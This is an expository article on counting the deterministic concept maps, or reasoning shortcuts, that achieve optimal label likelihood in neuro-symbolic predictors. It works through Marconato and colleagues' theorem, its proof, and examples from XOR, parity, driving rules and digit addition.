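# Counting the deterministic concept maps that satisfy a knowledge base on the training data

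## What is being counted, and why can correct rules allow more than one answer?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with logical reasoning. One common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, classifies inputs in two steps. A neural network turns a raw input, such as a dashcam photo, into named concepts ("red light", "pedestrian"), and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into a label ("stop"). This design is appealing because the labels comply with the rules and a person can see which concepts led to each decision.

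Reading a model's concepts is useful only if they mean what their names suggest, and training does not guarantee that. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) proved a formula for the number of deterministic ways to assign concepts that achieve the best possible score on the labels. One is the assignment the designers intended. Each of the others is a reasoning shortcut, which gets every training label right but some concepts wrong.

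### From image to label

A task of this kind has an input, a set of concepts, a set of labels and a knowledge base, K, of rules linking concepts to labels. A concept vector gives one value for each concept, for instance "red light: yes, pedestrian: no". A neural network called the concept extractor predicts the concepts, and the inference layer applies the rules. In the standard design, K fixes the inference layer in advance, so only the extractor is trained.

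The training data pair inputs with labels but usually don't include concept annotations, because marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of photos is expensive. Training therefore adjusts the extractor to maximise the label likelihood, which is the probability that the whole model gives to the correct labels, without checking the intermediate concepts.

A label does little to determine the concepts behind it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the subject, gives an example in which the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian", under a rule to stop for either. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. Training on the label "stop" pushes that probability towards 1, which raising either concept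 probability can achieve. A small rise for "red light" helps eight times as much as an equal rise for "pedestrian" (a factor of 0.8 against 0.1), because the red-light probability is already higher. If the photo actually shows a pedestrian under a green light, this training example mostly strengthens the wrong concept.

Research on shortcuts often studies three families of neuro-symbolic predictor. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all concept vectors that give a label under the rules, as in the calculation above, and training maximises that sum for the correct label. The semantic loss adds a penalty to an ordinary training loss, and this penalty grows as the extractor puts more probability on concept vectors that contradict the correct label. Logic tensor networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and training makes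 the rules as true as possible.

The families differ in how they treat an extractor that spreads its probability over several concept vectors. These differences disappear when the extractor puts all its probability on one vector. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues point out in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) that fuzzy and probabilistic inference layers behave identically on such definite predictions. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that all three families share the same definite optima. So one count of these optima describes the task for every family.

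### Two reasons to stop

The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images from which a model must infer which driving actions are safe. Reduced to two concepts, the rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise to go. The 2023 paper states the rule in one direction only (a red light or a pedestrian implies "stop"), which, taken literally, doesn't determine the label when neither is present. Counting needs the version in the 2026 overview, which uses "if and only if" and so gives every situation exactly one label.

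A network could report a red light whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never report a pedestrian. For a real red light, or for a pedestrian under a green light, it reports "red light" and the rule correctly gives "stop". On an empty road with a green light, it reports nothing and the car goes. This network never causes the wrong action, so its label likelihood is the same as that of a network that identifies everything correctly.

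More data of the same kind will not help, since the two networks agree on every possible example. The rule is also correct, since cars should stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Reasoning shortcuts therefore differ from the better-known shortcuts in machine learning, where a network relies on a coincidence in the data, such as a watermark or background that happens to appear with one class. Biased data can cause reasoning shortcuts too, but Marconato and colleagues stress that they also arise when the training set contains every combination of concepts.

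I think the reason people overlook this is the names.

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, only training ties a symbol such as "red light" to pixels, whereas in an ordinary logic program the symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean. Training on labels alone works equally well if "red light" stands for "anything one should stop for".

The confusion is harmless for a car that will only ever follow this one rule. Marconato and colleagues state in the 2026 overview that shortcuts leave both label accuracy and compliance with the rules intact. The confusion becomes a problem when someone uses the concepts for anything else.

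### The ambulance

Suppose engineers move the trained extractor into an autonomous ambulance, with a new rule that lets the ambulance cross red lights in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians. The rule is sensible, and the inference layer applies it correctly. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps onto the road. The extractor classifies the scene as a red light with no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

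*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) describes two maps that confuse pedestrians with red lights. One sends both to "red light", and the other sends both to "pedestrian". An ambulance using the first map can kill someone. The second map would only delay the ambulance, which would wait at every red light, even in an emergency, because the map would report a pedestrian there. Both maps score perfectly under the original rule, so nothing in training favours the safer one.

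Explanations can be wrong even when the rule stays the same. With the first map, the car's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light that is not there. Formal verification has the same problem, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true is of little use if "pedestrian" is never true.

Some experimental evidence on the ambulance case comes from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), in which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues trained several models on synthetic 3D traffic scenes under the normal traffic rules, then tested them under rules with an emergency exception. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. F1 on the labels fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for logic tensor networks. Their F1 on the concepts had been poor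 from the start, at 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

This result is expected if bad concepts fail under a new rule, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of confusing pedestrians with red lights. The scenes involve about twenty concepts, and errors in any of them could contribute. A plain neural network, which has no rules to swap, fell much further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so the neuro-symbolic models kept some of their advantage.

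### The same example in symbols

The true concept vector is g and the predicted one is c, each in the order (red light, pedestrian), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The inference layer is a function β that gives the label for each concept vector: β(0,0) is "go", and β(1,0), β(0,1) and β(1,1) are all "stop". A label class is the set of all concept vectors with the same label, so the "stop" class contains three vectors and the "go" class contains one.

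A concept map α gives, for each true concept vector, the vector that the model predicts. It ignores other differences between images, so all photos with a pedestrian and no red light count as the single case (0,1). This assumes that each image has exactly one true concept vector and that the extractor predicts the same vector for all images that share a true vector. The intended map is the identity, where every predicted vector equals the true one.

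The table sets out two other maps. Under the first, pedestrians register as red lights. Under the second, pedestrians do not register at all.

| True vector g | Correct label β(g) | First map: α(g) | Resulting label | Second map: α(g) | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | (0,0) | go | (0,0) | go |
| (1,0) | stop | (1,0) | stop | (1,0) | stop |
| (0,1) | stop | (1,0) | stop | (0,0) | **go** |
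| (1,1) | stop | (1,0) | stop | (1,0) | stop |

The maps differ in only one row. The first preserves all four labels, but the second fails on (0,1), a pedestrian with no red light, where the correct label is "stop" and the model outputs "go".

That failure lowers training accuracy only if (0,1) is in the training support, the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data with non-zero probability. If pedestrians in the data appear only with red lights, then (0,1) is outside the support and the second map also gets every training label right, even though a car using it would ignore pedestrians.

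A deterministic optimum is a concept map that yields the correct label for every vector in the training support:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training support.

"Deterministic" means that the map picks one definite vector each time. A model can also spread its probability over several vectors that all give "stop". Such a prediction may also be optimal, but the 2023 formula does not count it. The intended map is the identity, α(g) = g, which always satisfies the condition because it makes the two sides identical. A reasoning shortcut is any optimum of the label likelihood other than the intended one, so every deterministic optimum except the identity is a reasoning shortcut.

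Other papers describe the same thing in different terms. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) refers to a relabelling that leaves the output unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the condition as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding all the mappings that satisfy a given list of constraints.

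The condition also shows why a correct rule can allow more than one answer. It compares only labels, not concept vectors, so when several concept vectors share a label, the model can substitute one for another without changing the label. A rule that gave each concept vector its own label would prevent this, at least for vectors in the training support, but most useful rules discard information. The driving rule, for example, maps four situations to two actions.

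Counting becomes possible when we move from networks to concept maps. A network has a vast number of possible weight settings, but there are only 4⁴ = 256 functions from four concept vectors to four concept vectors. An unrestricted extractor reads the whole image at once and can realise all 256. A per-part extractor predicts each concept from its own part of the input, so it can realise fewer. For given rules, training support and kind of extractor, the question is how many of the available maps preserve every training label, and when the intended map is the only one that does.

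## Why does the count equal the number of label-preserving maps?

Training adjusts the weights of a neural network to raise a probability, whereas checking a concept map only means comparing a few labels. Marconato and colleagues connected the two in Theorem 2 of their 2023 paper. Under two assumptions, the number of deterministic optima of the label likelihood is

N = Σ over α ∈ A of 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g ∈ supp(G) }

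The symbols mean the following:

- A is the set of concept maps that the extractor can realise. The sum Σ has one term for each map in A.
- supp(G) is the training support.
- β(g) is the correct label for the true vector g, and β(α(g)) is the label that the rules give once the model has replaced g with α(g).
- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false.

The formula counts the maps that the extractor can realise and that keep the correct label on every true concept vector in the training support.

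For the driving rule and an unrestricted extractor, the sum has 256 terms. The map that reports pedestrians as red lights adds 1, and the map that misses pedestrians adds 0 unless (0,1) is outside the support. The identity adds 1 whenever the extractor can realise it, so N is at least 1 in that case.

The definition of a deterministic optimum already contains the condition β(α(g)) = β(g), but the link to training needs proof. The likelihood depends on what a network does with millions of different images, and it isn't obvious that a table of four rows can represent them.

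### What the theorem assumes

Marconato and colleagues assume that each example is generated from a true concept vector g and a style s that is independent of g. Style covers everything in the image that doesn't affect the label, such as handwriting or weather. A function f turns the pair into an image, x = f(g, s), and the rules give the label.

Their recoverability assumption is that f is invertible, so that an image determines the concepts behind it. It excludes, for example, fog so thick that an empty road and a road with a pedestrian could produce the same photo. (The assumption as stated is stronger than the count requires. It makes the style recoverable too, and it requires f to be smooth in s, but the proof only ever uses the part of the inverse that returns the concepts.)

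Under the single-label assumption, β assigns exactly one label to each concept vector. Addition satisfies this because two digits have only one sum, but the one-directional version of the driving rule does not, because it allows more than one label when the road is empty and the light is green.

The theorem also assumes that the model has the right list of concepts, with the right possible values, and that the likelihood is averaged over the whole data distribution rather than a finite training set. With a finite set, an extractor could output anything for images outside it. The theorem therefore describes the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

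### A ceiling on the likelihood

The first step of the proof is to replace images with concept vectors. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to label y for image x. Many images share the same true concept vector g, and p(y | g) is the average of p(y | x) over those images.

The log-likelihood is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm is a concave function, so an average of logs never exceeds the log of the average. This is Jensen's inequality. Suppose two equally likely photos show a pedestrian under a green light, and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The average of the two logs is about −0.40, while the log of the average probability, 0.7, is about −0.36. Averaging over all concept vectors and their labels gives

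average of log p(y | x) ≤ average of log p(y | g).

Marconato and colleagues rewrite the right-hand side as the average over g of −KL − H. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's label probabilities for g are from the true ones, and is zero only when the two match. H, the entropy, measures how uncertain the label remains given the true concepts. Training can change KL but not H.

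So far this is only an upper bound, which is not enough for counting because a model can maximise an upper bound without maximising the quantity it bounds. If that happened here, the formula would include concept maps whose networks do not reach the best likelihood.

### Why the bound is tight at the top

Under the single-label assumption, g determines the label, so H is zero. The right-hand side becomes the average of log p(β(g) | g), the log-probability of the one correct label. Probabilities are at most 1, so their logs are at most 0, and neither side of the inequality can be positive.

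The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 0 exactly when the right-hand side does. If an extractor makes the left-hand side 0 on images, the right-hand side is also 0, because it lies between the left-hand side and 0. Conversely, suppose the right-hand side is 0. Then p(β(g) | g) = 1 for every g in the training support. Since p(β(g) | g) is an average of numbers that are at most 1, all of them must equal 1, except on a set of images with total probability zero. The model therefore gives the correct label probability 1 on almost every image, so the left-hand side is 0 too.

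This maximum is attainable because of recoverability, which means that the image determines the concepts. An extractor that reports them correctly therefore scores 0. Without recoverability, the same foggy photo could come from an empty road or from a road with a pedestrian. It would then appear in the data with both labels, and no model can give both labels probability 1.

The published proof of the first of these directions is longer and uses information theory. An image determines its concepts and affects the label only through them, so the image and the concepts carry the same amount of information about the label. A model with the best likelihood on images therefore also has KL equal to zero on concept vectors. The advantage of this longer proof is that it doesn't need the single-label assumption. Only the return direction, from concept vectors back to images, uses that assumption.

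### One extractor for each map

The argument up to this point concerns label probabilities. Counting requires a match between extractors and concept maps.

A deterministic extractor that outputs the same vector for all images with the same true concepts g defines a map α, where α(g) is its output for those images. Conversely, because g is recoverable from the image, any map α defines an extractor that recovers g and outputs α(g). These two conversions undo each other, so the maps and these extractors correspond one-to-one.

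If p(c | g), the model's concept prediction for a true vector g, is deterministic, then the extractor behind it is deterministic too, and there is only one. This holds even though p(c | g) is an average over images, which could in general hide differences between them. Suppose that over all photos of a pedestrian under a green light, the average prediction puts its entire weight on (1,0), "red light, no pedestrian". Then the extractor must put all its weight on (1,0) for each of these photos, except possibly a group with probability zero, because any other group with a different prediction would have shifted some of the average's weight.

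This fails when the average is spread out. A half-and-half split between "red light" and "pedestrian" could come from a network that gives each a probability of one half on every photo, or from one that outputs "red light" for pedestrians by day and "pedestrian" by night. The second network gives one definite vector for each photo and gets every label right, but it has no term in the sum because its output depends on style as well as on the true concepts. "Deterministic" in Theorem 2 means that the true concepts alone determine the output.

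In this argument, an extractor is a function from images to concept vectors. Many different weight settings can compute the same function, so N does not count networks. Each map counts once, regardless of how easily training finds it.

### Why every check must pass

If the model always replaces the concept vector g with α(g), it gives the correct label probability 1 when β(α(g)) = β(g) and probability 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is therefore 0 in the first case and minus infinity in the second. A single failure on a concept vector that occurs with non-zero probability makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity, however well the map does on the others.

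A deterministic map thus scores either 0 or minus infinity. The formula combines the checks with a logical "and" (which Marconato and colleagues write as ⋀) because passing one check cannot make up for failing another. It uses the training support rather than the frequencies of the concept vectors because failing on a concept vector rules out a map whether that vector makes up a millionth of the data or half of it.

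Real training can end at a solution that Theorem 2 excludes. Suppose pedestrians under a green light make up one photo in a thousand, and a network gives "stop" a probability of only 0.01 on those photos but is perfect on the rest. Its average log-likelihood is 0.001 × log 0.01, or about −0.005. That is not an optimum, but a training run could easily stop there.

### Three losses with the same definite optima

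The proof uses the likelihood as DeepProbLog computes it. The semantic loss and logic tensor networks train on other quantities, but an appendix by Marconato and colleagues explains why they have the same deterministic optima. This is because, when the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector, each loss depends only on whether that vector belongs to the label class of the correct label.

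| Family | Quantity in training | Vector in the correct label class | Vector in another label class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | log-probability of the correct label (to maximise) | log 1 = 0, the best value | log 0 = −∞ |
| Semantic loss | −log of the probability on the correct label class (to minimise) | −log 1 = 0, the best value | −log 0 = +∞ |
| Logic tensor networks | 1 minus the degree to which the rules hold (to minimise) | 1 − 1 = 0, the best value | 1 − 0 = 1, the worst value |

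The row for logic tensor networks depends on fuzzy logic agreeing with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. These networks compute "red light or pedestrian" as a + b − ab, where a and b are the degrees to which the two concepts hold. With a = 1 and b = 0 the result is 1, and with both at 0 it is 0, just as in ordinary logic. Fuzzy operators differ from one another only at values strictly between 0 and 1, and a definite prediction has no such values. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues specify that the operators must come from a t-norm, a fuzzy version of "and" that agrees with the ordinary one at 0 and 1.

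The argument needs one more step for the semantic loss, because a separate neural layer predicts the label from the concepts and the penalty is not used at test time. The total loss reaches its minimum only if that layer also outputs the correct label for each concept vector it receives. This is always possible in principle, because under the single-label assumption no vector belongs to two label classes. According to the overview, the semantic loss does not strictly fit the two-stage description of a predictor, but the description is still a useful abstraction.

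### From the workshop paper to the overview

Marconato, Teso and Passerini first presented the count in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (NeSy 2023). In earlier work on continual learning (training on a sequence of tasks), they had shown that a model reaches the best likelihood only if every concept vector it might predict is consistent with the correct label. In the 2023 paper, they asked how many deterministic models meet this condition.

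This early version is narrower than Theorem 2. It covers only DeepProbLog, with yes-or-no concepts and noise-free data that contain every combination of concepts. It also assumes that images depend only on the concepts, although according to a footnote, adding style would require minimal changes. The result is a product over the labels, which is quick to evaluate but correct only if the extractor can realise every map and no combination of concepts is missing from the data.

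Later the same year, Marconato and colleagues replaced the product with the sum over maps in a paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The sum is slower to evaluate, but it stays correct when the data leave out combinations or the architecture excludes some maps. They also accounted for style and for concepts with more than two values, and added the argument about the other two families.

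The overview followed in October 2025 as a preprint, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in July 2026. In it, Marconato and colleagues reorganise the assumptions under three names:

- Completeness: the input affects the label only through the true concepts.
- Extrapolability: each input has one definite true concept vector.
- Determinism: each concept vector has one label.

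Determinism is a new name for the single-label assumption, and Completeness and Extrapolability together replace the recoverability assumption. The main change is that the 2023 paper begins with concepts and style and generates an image from them, whereas the overview begins with the image and assumes a function that returns its concepts. The overview's statement therefore omits style, which the proof never needed to recover. According to the overview, both assumptions about definiteness hold for the traffic task and for the addition of handwritten digits.

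The NeurIPS paper uses "reasoning shortcut" for an extractor, which predicts concepts from images, while the overview uses it for a map between concept vectors. The overview calls a model that reaches the best likelihood but gets its training concepts wrong a "shortcut predictor". For deterministic optima, the one-to-one match makes this mostly a difference in vocabulary. The difference matters when a model is right about every concept vector in the training support but wrong about one outside it, because its map then differs from the identity and is a reasoning shortcut in the overview's sense.

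According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li (2025) turned a neuro-symbolic task into a constraint satisfaction problem and proved that the task is learnable exactly when that problem has a unique solution. He and Li's enumeration resembles the sum over maps but includes only shortcuts that cause concept errors on data like the training data.

### One or zero

These papers' counts for the same task differ by one. The 2023 formula includes the intended map, while the overview's version of the theorem subtracts 1 to count only the shortcuts. A task without deterministic shortcuts therefore has a count of one under the 2023 formula and zero under the overview's version.

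Directly below the formula that subtracts 1, the overview mistakenly says that a task admits shortcuts when the count is "greater than 1". With the subtraction, the threshold should be greater than 0. The overview's own example of two-bit XOR, where the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, shows the problem. If one shared network reads each bit separately, the overview finds a single shortcut, which flips both bits. The 2023 formula gives 2 for this task and the overview's formula gives 1, so the task would count as free of shortcuts under the "greater than 1" threshold. The theorem on identifiability soon afterwards has the correct threshold, a count of zero.

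The NeurIPS paper has a similar but smaller ambiguity. It notes that the count is always at least one and that all optima beyond the intended one are shortcuts, then says the formula gives "their exact number". A reader could take this to mean the number of shortcuts, but the formula does not subtract the intended optimum from the count.

From here on, all counts follow the 2023 convention and include the intended map. A count of N therefore means that there are N − 1 deterministic shortcuts, so a count of one means that there are none.

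### Four things that can change the count

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors behind deterministic shortcuts, and each has a place in the formula.

The knowledge base determines β and therefore which concept vectors share a label. Rules that assign different labels to more vectors make the equality harder to satisfy. The training support determines how many equalities a map must satisfy, so adding a new combination of concepts to the data can remove maps from the count but never add any. The architecture determines A, the list of candidate maps, and an extractor that can realise fewer maps has fewer incorrect ones it could learn.

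The loss is harder to see because it has no symbol of its own. It enters through the proof, where maximising the label likelihood required only β(α(g)) = β(g). A loss with an additional term, such as a penalty for wrong concepts on a few annotated images, would add another condition inside the braces.

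## How many maps survive when the network reads the whole input at once?

If the extractor is unrestricted and every concept vector occurs in the training data, the sum in Theorem 2 reduces to a short product.

Take a true concept vector g with label y. A map preserves the label of g exactly when it sends g to a member of y's label class. If the class has n_y members, g has n_y acceptable destinations, one of which is g itself. An unrestricted extractor can choose the destination of each vector independently, so the numbers of choices multiply. The class contains n_y vectors with n_y choices each, which makes n_y^(n_y) combinations, and multiplying over the labels gives

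N = Π over labels y of n_y^(n_y).

Marconato and colleagues derive this product in an appendix to the 2023 paper. (The appendix misprints the condition on the maps as β(α(g)) = α(g), which equates a label with a concept vector. The right-hand side should be β(g).)

The derivation uses both conditions. An extractor that reads each part of the input separately cannot map each vector independently of the others, and a vector missing from the data could be mapped to any vector, not just one in its own class.

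With |C| concept vectors, there are |C|^|C| maps. Dividing N by this number gives the chance that a map chosen uniformly at random preserves every label.

### Two-bit XOR

Label 0 has the class {(0,0), (1,1)} and label 1 has {(0,1), (1,0)}. Each class has two members, so N = 2² × 2² = 16, out of 4⁴ = 256 maps. Here are five of the sixteen:

| True vector g | Intended map | Exchange the two bits | Flip both bits | Report equal bits as (1,1) | Put the XOR in the second bit |
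|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) |

A map can do four things with the pair (0,0) and (1,1): keep both, swap them, send both to (0,0) or send both to (1,1). It has the same four options for the other pair. The two choices are independent, so there are sixteen maps in total.

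In the last column, the extractor computes the XOR itself and stores the answer in the second bit, while the first bit is always 0. The inference layer then computes 0 XOR the answer, which leaves the answer unchanged. The neural network therefore does all the reasoning, and the "concepts" only encode the label.

### Longer parities

The parity of n bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two-bit XOR is the case n = 2. Half of the 2ⁿ concept vectors have each parity, which gives two classes of size 2^(n−1). The exponent in each class's factor is (n−1) × 2^(n−1), and multiplying the two factors adds their exponents:

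N = 2^((n−1)2ⁿ), out of 2^(n2ⁿ) maps.

| Bits | Surviving maps | All maps | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 16,777,216 | 1/256 |
| 4 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/65,536 |
| 5 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | about 1 in 4.3 billion |

The share is 2^(−2ⁿ), so each extra bit squares it. Yet the number of shortcuts explodes.

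Considering one true vector at a time explains both trends. A random destination has the correct parity with probability 1/2, however many bits there are. A map must give all 2ⁿ vectors destinations with the correct parity, so a random map survives with probability (1/2)^(2ⁿ). But each vector still has 2^(n−1) possible destinations, and that number doubles with each extra bit. The number of survivors therefore grows, but more slowly than the total number of maps.

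The small share of surviving maps does not make a wrong map an unlikely result of training, because training searches for maps that fit the labels rather than drawing maps at random. For three-bit parity, 65,535 wrong maps fit the labels.

### Driving and adding

In the driving rule, "go" has one concept vector and "stop" has three, so N = 1¹ × 3³ = 27 of the 256 maps survive. Fewer survive for two-bit XOR, although it also has four concept vectors and two labels. An even split between the labels gives the smallest product, because moving a vector from the smaller class to the larger one multiplies the larger class's factor by more than it divides the smaller class's factor.

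All 27 maps get the empty road right, since (0,0) is alone in its class. They differ in what they do with the other three situations, and for the ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency this matters a great deal:

- 4 maps report a pedestrian exactly when there is one. The ambulance behaves correctly with these, even if some of them get the red light wrong.
- 8 maps report every real pedestrian but also report one when there is only a red light. The ambulance stops needlessly.
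- 15 maps miss a pedestrian in at least one situation, so the ambulance can drive on when it should stop.

More than half of the maps that are perfect for the car are thus dangerous in the ambulance. (That is a share of the maps, not the chance that training picks one of them.)

With extra concepts, more maps survive unless the labels also become more specific. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues includes a version with a third concept, "green light", where "go" requires a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven concept vectors all mean "stop", so N = 7⁷ = 823,543.

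Adding two bits is much less ambiguous. The sums 0 and 2 each have one concept vector, and the sum 1 has two, (0,1) and (1,0), so the count is 1 × 2² × 1 = 4. One map keeps (0,1) and (1,0) as they are, one swaps them, one sends both to (0,1), and one sends both to (1,0).

For two digits from 0 to 9, there are 100 concept vectors and 19 possible sums. Only one pair gives 0, two pairs give 1, and so on up to the ten pairs that give 9. After that the class sizes fall again, down to the single pair (9,9) that gives 18. Each size from 1 to 9 therefore occurs twice and the size 10 occurs once:

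N = (1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰.

The product in brackets is about 2.158 × 10³⁴. Its square is about 4.66 × 10⁶⁸, and multiplying by 10¹⁰ gives N ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. There are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ maps in total, so about one in 2 × 10¹²¹ survives.

(0,0) and (9,9) are the only digit pairs that all of these maps identify correctly. One surviving map outputs (0, y) for every sum y up to 9 and (9, y − 9) for larger sums, so the network does the addition and the rule only adds 0 or 9.

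### Why separate counts cannot simply be multiplied

The full BDD-OIA dataset has 21 concepts and several labels per image. In the 2023 appendix, Marconato and colleagues split the concepts into three groups: nine that decide between moving forward and stopping, six for turning left and six for turning right. They find label classes of size 1, 7 and 280 in the forward/stop group, and of size 7 and 57 in each turning group. Multiplying all the factors, they arrive at

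1¹ × 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ × 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷,

which is about 10⁹⁰³.

The product of the three groups' counts is too small for an unrestricted extractor, because it includes only maps in which each group's predictions depend on that group's true concepts alone. If the extractor reads the whole scene, its predictions for the left-turn concepts can also depend on whether there is a red light ahead.

If an image contains two two-bit XOR problems and the network reads each one separately, 16 maps survive for each problem, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 in total. If the network reads the whole image at once, the combined task has 16 concept vectors and four possible pairs of labels, with four vectors for each pair, so the product formula gives (4⁴)⁴ = 4,294,967,296 maps. One of the additional maps flips both bits of the first problem only when the second problem shows (1,1).

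For BDD-OIA, a label class should contain all concept vectors with the same combination of labels, so its size is the product of three group sizes. With the published group sizes, this gives a count with about 6.7 million digits. Either number of maps is too large to check one by one, so the difference doesn't matter in practice here, but multiplying counts would mislead on small tasks with several labels.

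### When only the intended map remains

*With an unrestricted extractor and full support, the count is one exactly when every label has a single concept vector.*

If every n_y is 1, every factor is 1¹ = 1, so N = 1. If some label has two or more concept vectors, its factor is at least 2² = 4. No other factor is below 1, so N is at least 4.

The condition is that β is injective, meaning that it never gives two inputs the same output. It also follows that the count here cannot be 2 or 3, so the sum of two bits, with a count of 4, has the smallest count an ambiguous task can have.

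In the overview, Marconato and colleagues prove for extractors, too, that the optimum is not unique when β is not injective.

Injectivity is a demanding condition. It requires at least as many labels as concept vectors, which rules out digit addition (19 labels for 100 vectors) and any yes-or-no decision based on two or more yes-or-no concepts. Reading two digits as a two-digit number would satisfy it, because 47 can only come from a 4 followed by a 7. However, the condition holds only when each label determines every concept, so the labels already provide the full concept annotation that the designers hoped to avoid.

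When the condition fails, the surviving maps get as many concept vectors right on average as there are labels, with equal weight on each map. A vector in a class of size n_y goes to itself in 1/n_y of the maps, so each class contributes n_y × 1/n_y = 1 correct vector on average. The average is therefore 19 correct vectors out of 100 for digit addition and 2 out of 2ⁿ for parity.

### Knowledge complexity

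*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) approaches the problem through statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model's training performance predicts its errors. It defines knowledge complexity as the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out, weighted by how often each label occurs. A high value is good because the label leaves few concept vectors possible.

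When each concept vector has one label, a label y rules out every vector outside its class, so

knowledge complexity = |C| − average of n_y.

In the driving example, "go" rules out three vectors and "stop" rules out one. If all four situations are equally common, "stop" occurs three quarters of the time and the knowledge complexity is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. The largest possible value is |C| − 1 = 3. (The overview prints this upper bound as a strict inequality, but its later discussion correctly treats the maximum as attainable.)

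Yang and colleagues' theorem, as the overview presents it, concerns two risks. The label risk is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct label, and the concept risk is the same average for the true concept vector. If the knowledge complexity is below |C| − 1, some extractor has a label risk of zero while its concept risk grows without limit.

Photos of a pedestrian under a green light, (0,1), show why. Suppose the extractor gives this vector a small probability ε and gives "red light, no pedestrian" the remaining 1 − ε. Both vectors mean "stop", so the label still gets probability 1 and the label risk is zero. The concept risk includes the share of such photos multiplied by −log ε, which goes to infinity as ε approaches 0. At ε = 0, the extractor is one of the 26 deterministic shortcuts.

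The same construction works for any rule with two concept vectors in one label class. If the knowledge complexity is below |C| − 1, the average class size is above 1, so at least one label in the data must have a class with more than one concept vector. The two theories agree because, with full support, the knowledge complexity reaches its maximum exactly when every n_y is 1, and N = 1 under the same condition. Both results rely on an extractor that can make any substitution within a class.

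The risk can be infinite even when the damage is small. A single confused vector is enough, even if it makes up only one photo in a million, because −log 0 is infinite. *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning* (He and Li, 2025) gives a better sense of the extent of the damage by showing that, as the data grow, the expected concept error depends on how much the solutions of the task's constraints disagree with one another.

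Away from the all-or-nothing verdict, the count and the knowledge complexity measure different things. The table assumes that all concept vectors are equally common.

| Task | Knowledge complexity | Largest possible value | Surviving maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two bits | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-bit XOR | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Red light or pedestrian | 1.5 | 3 | 27 |
| Three-bit parity | 4 | 7 | 65,536 |
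| Sum of two digits | 93.3 | 99 | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |

Among the three tasks with four concept vectors, those with higher knowledge complexity have fewer surviving maps. This pattern does not hold across tasks of different sizes. Digit addition has a knowledge complexity at 94% of its maximum, because a typical sum rules out most of the 100 digit pairs, yet it has by far the most shortcuts.

Even tasks of the same size can have the same knowledge complexity but different counts. With eight equally common concept vectors, label classes of size 3, 3, 1 and 1 give a knowledge complexity of 5.5 and a count of 3³ × 3³ = 729. Classes of size 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the same knowledge complexity but a count of 4⁴ = 256. Label frequencies can also change the knowledge complexity without changing the count. If "stop" made up 90% of the driving data instead of 75%, the knowledge complexity would fall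 from 1.5 to 1.2, while the count would stay at 27.

Some experimental evidence supports using knowledge complexity as a guide. Yang and colleagues report on their project page that shortcut risk fell as the complexity of the knowledge base rose, both for neuro-symbolic predictors and for abductive learning. Abductive learning works backwards from the correct label to a matching concept vector and trains the extractor on that vector. Its results also depended heavily on how it measured the distance between the extractor's prediction and the candidate vectors. Neither the knowledge complexity nor the count includes this choice of distance measure.

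## When does reading each part of the input separately leave only the intended map?

Most of the sixteen maps that survive for two-bit XOR need a network that processes both bits together. To exchange the bits, for example, the network must output the second bit as the first concept, which an extractor that reads each bit separately can't do. Of the five XOR maps in the earlier table, such an extractor can implement only the intended map and the one that flips both bits.

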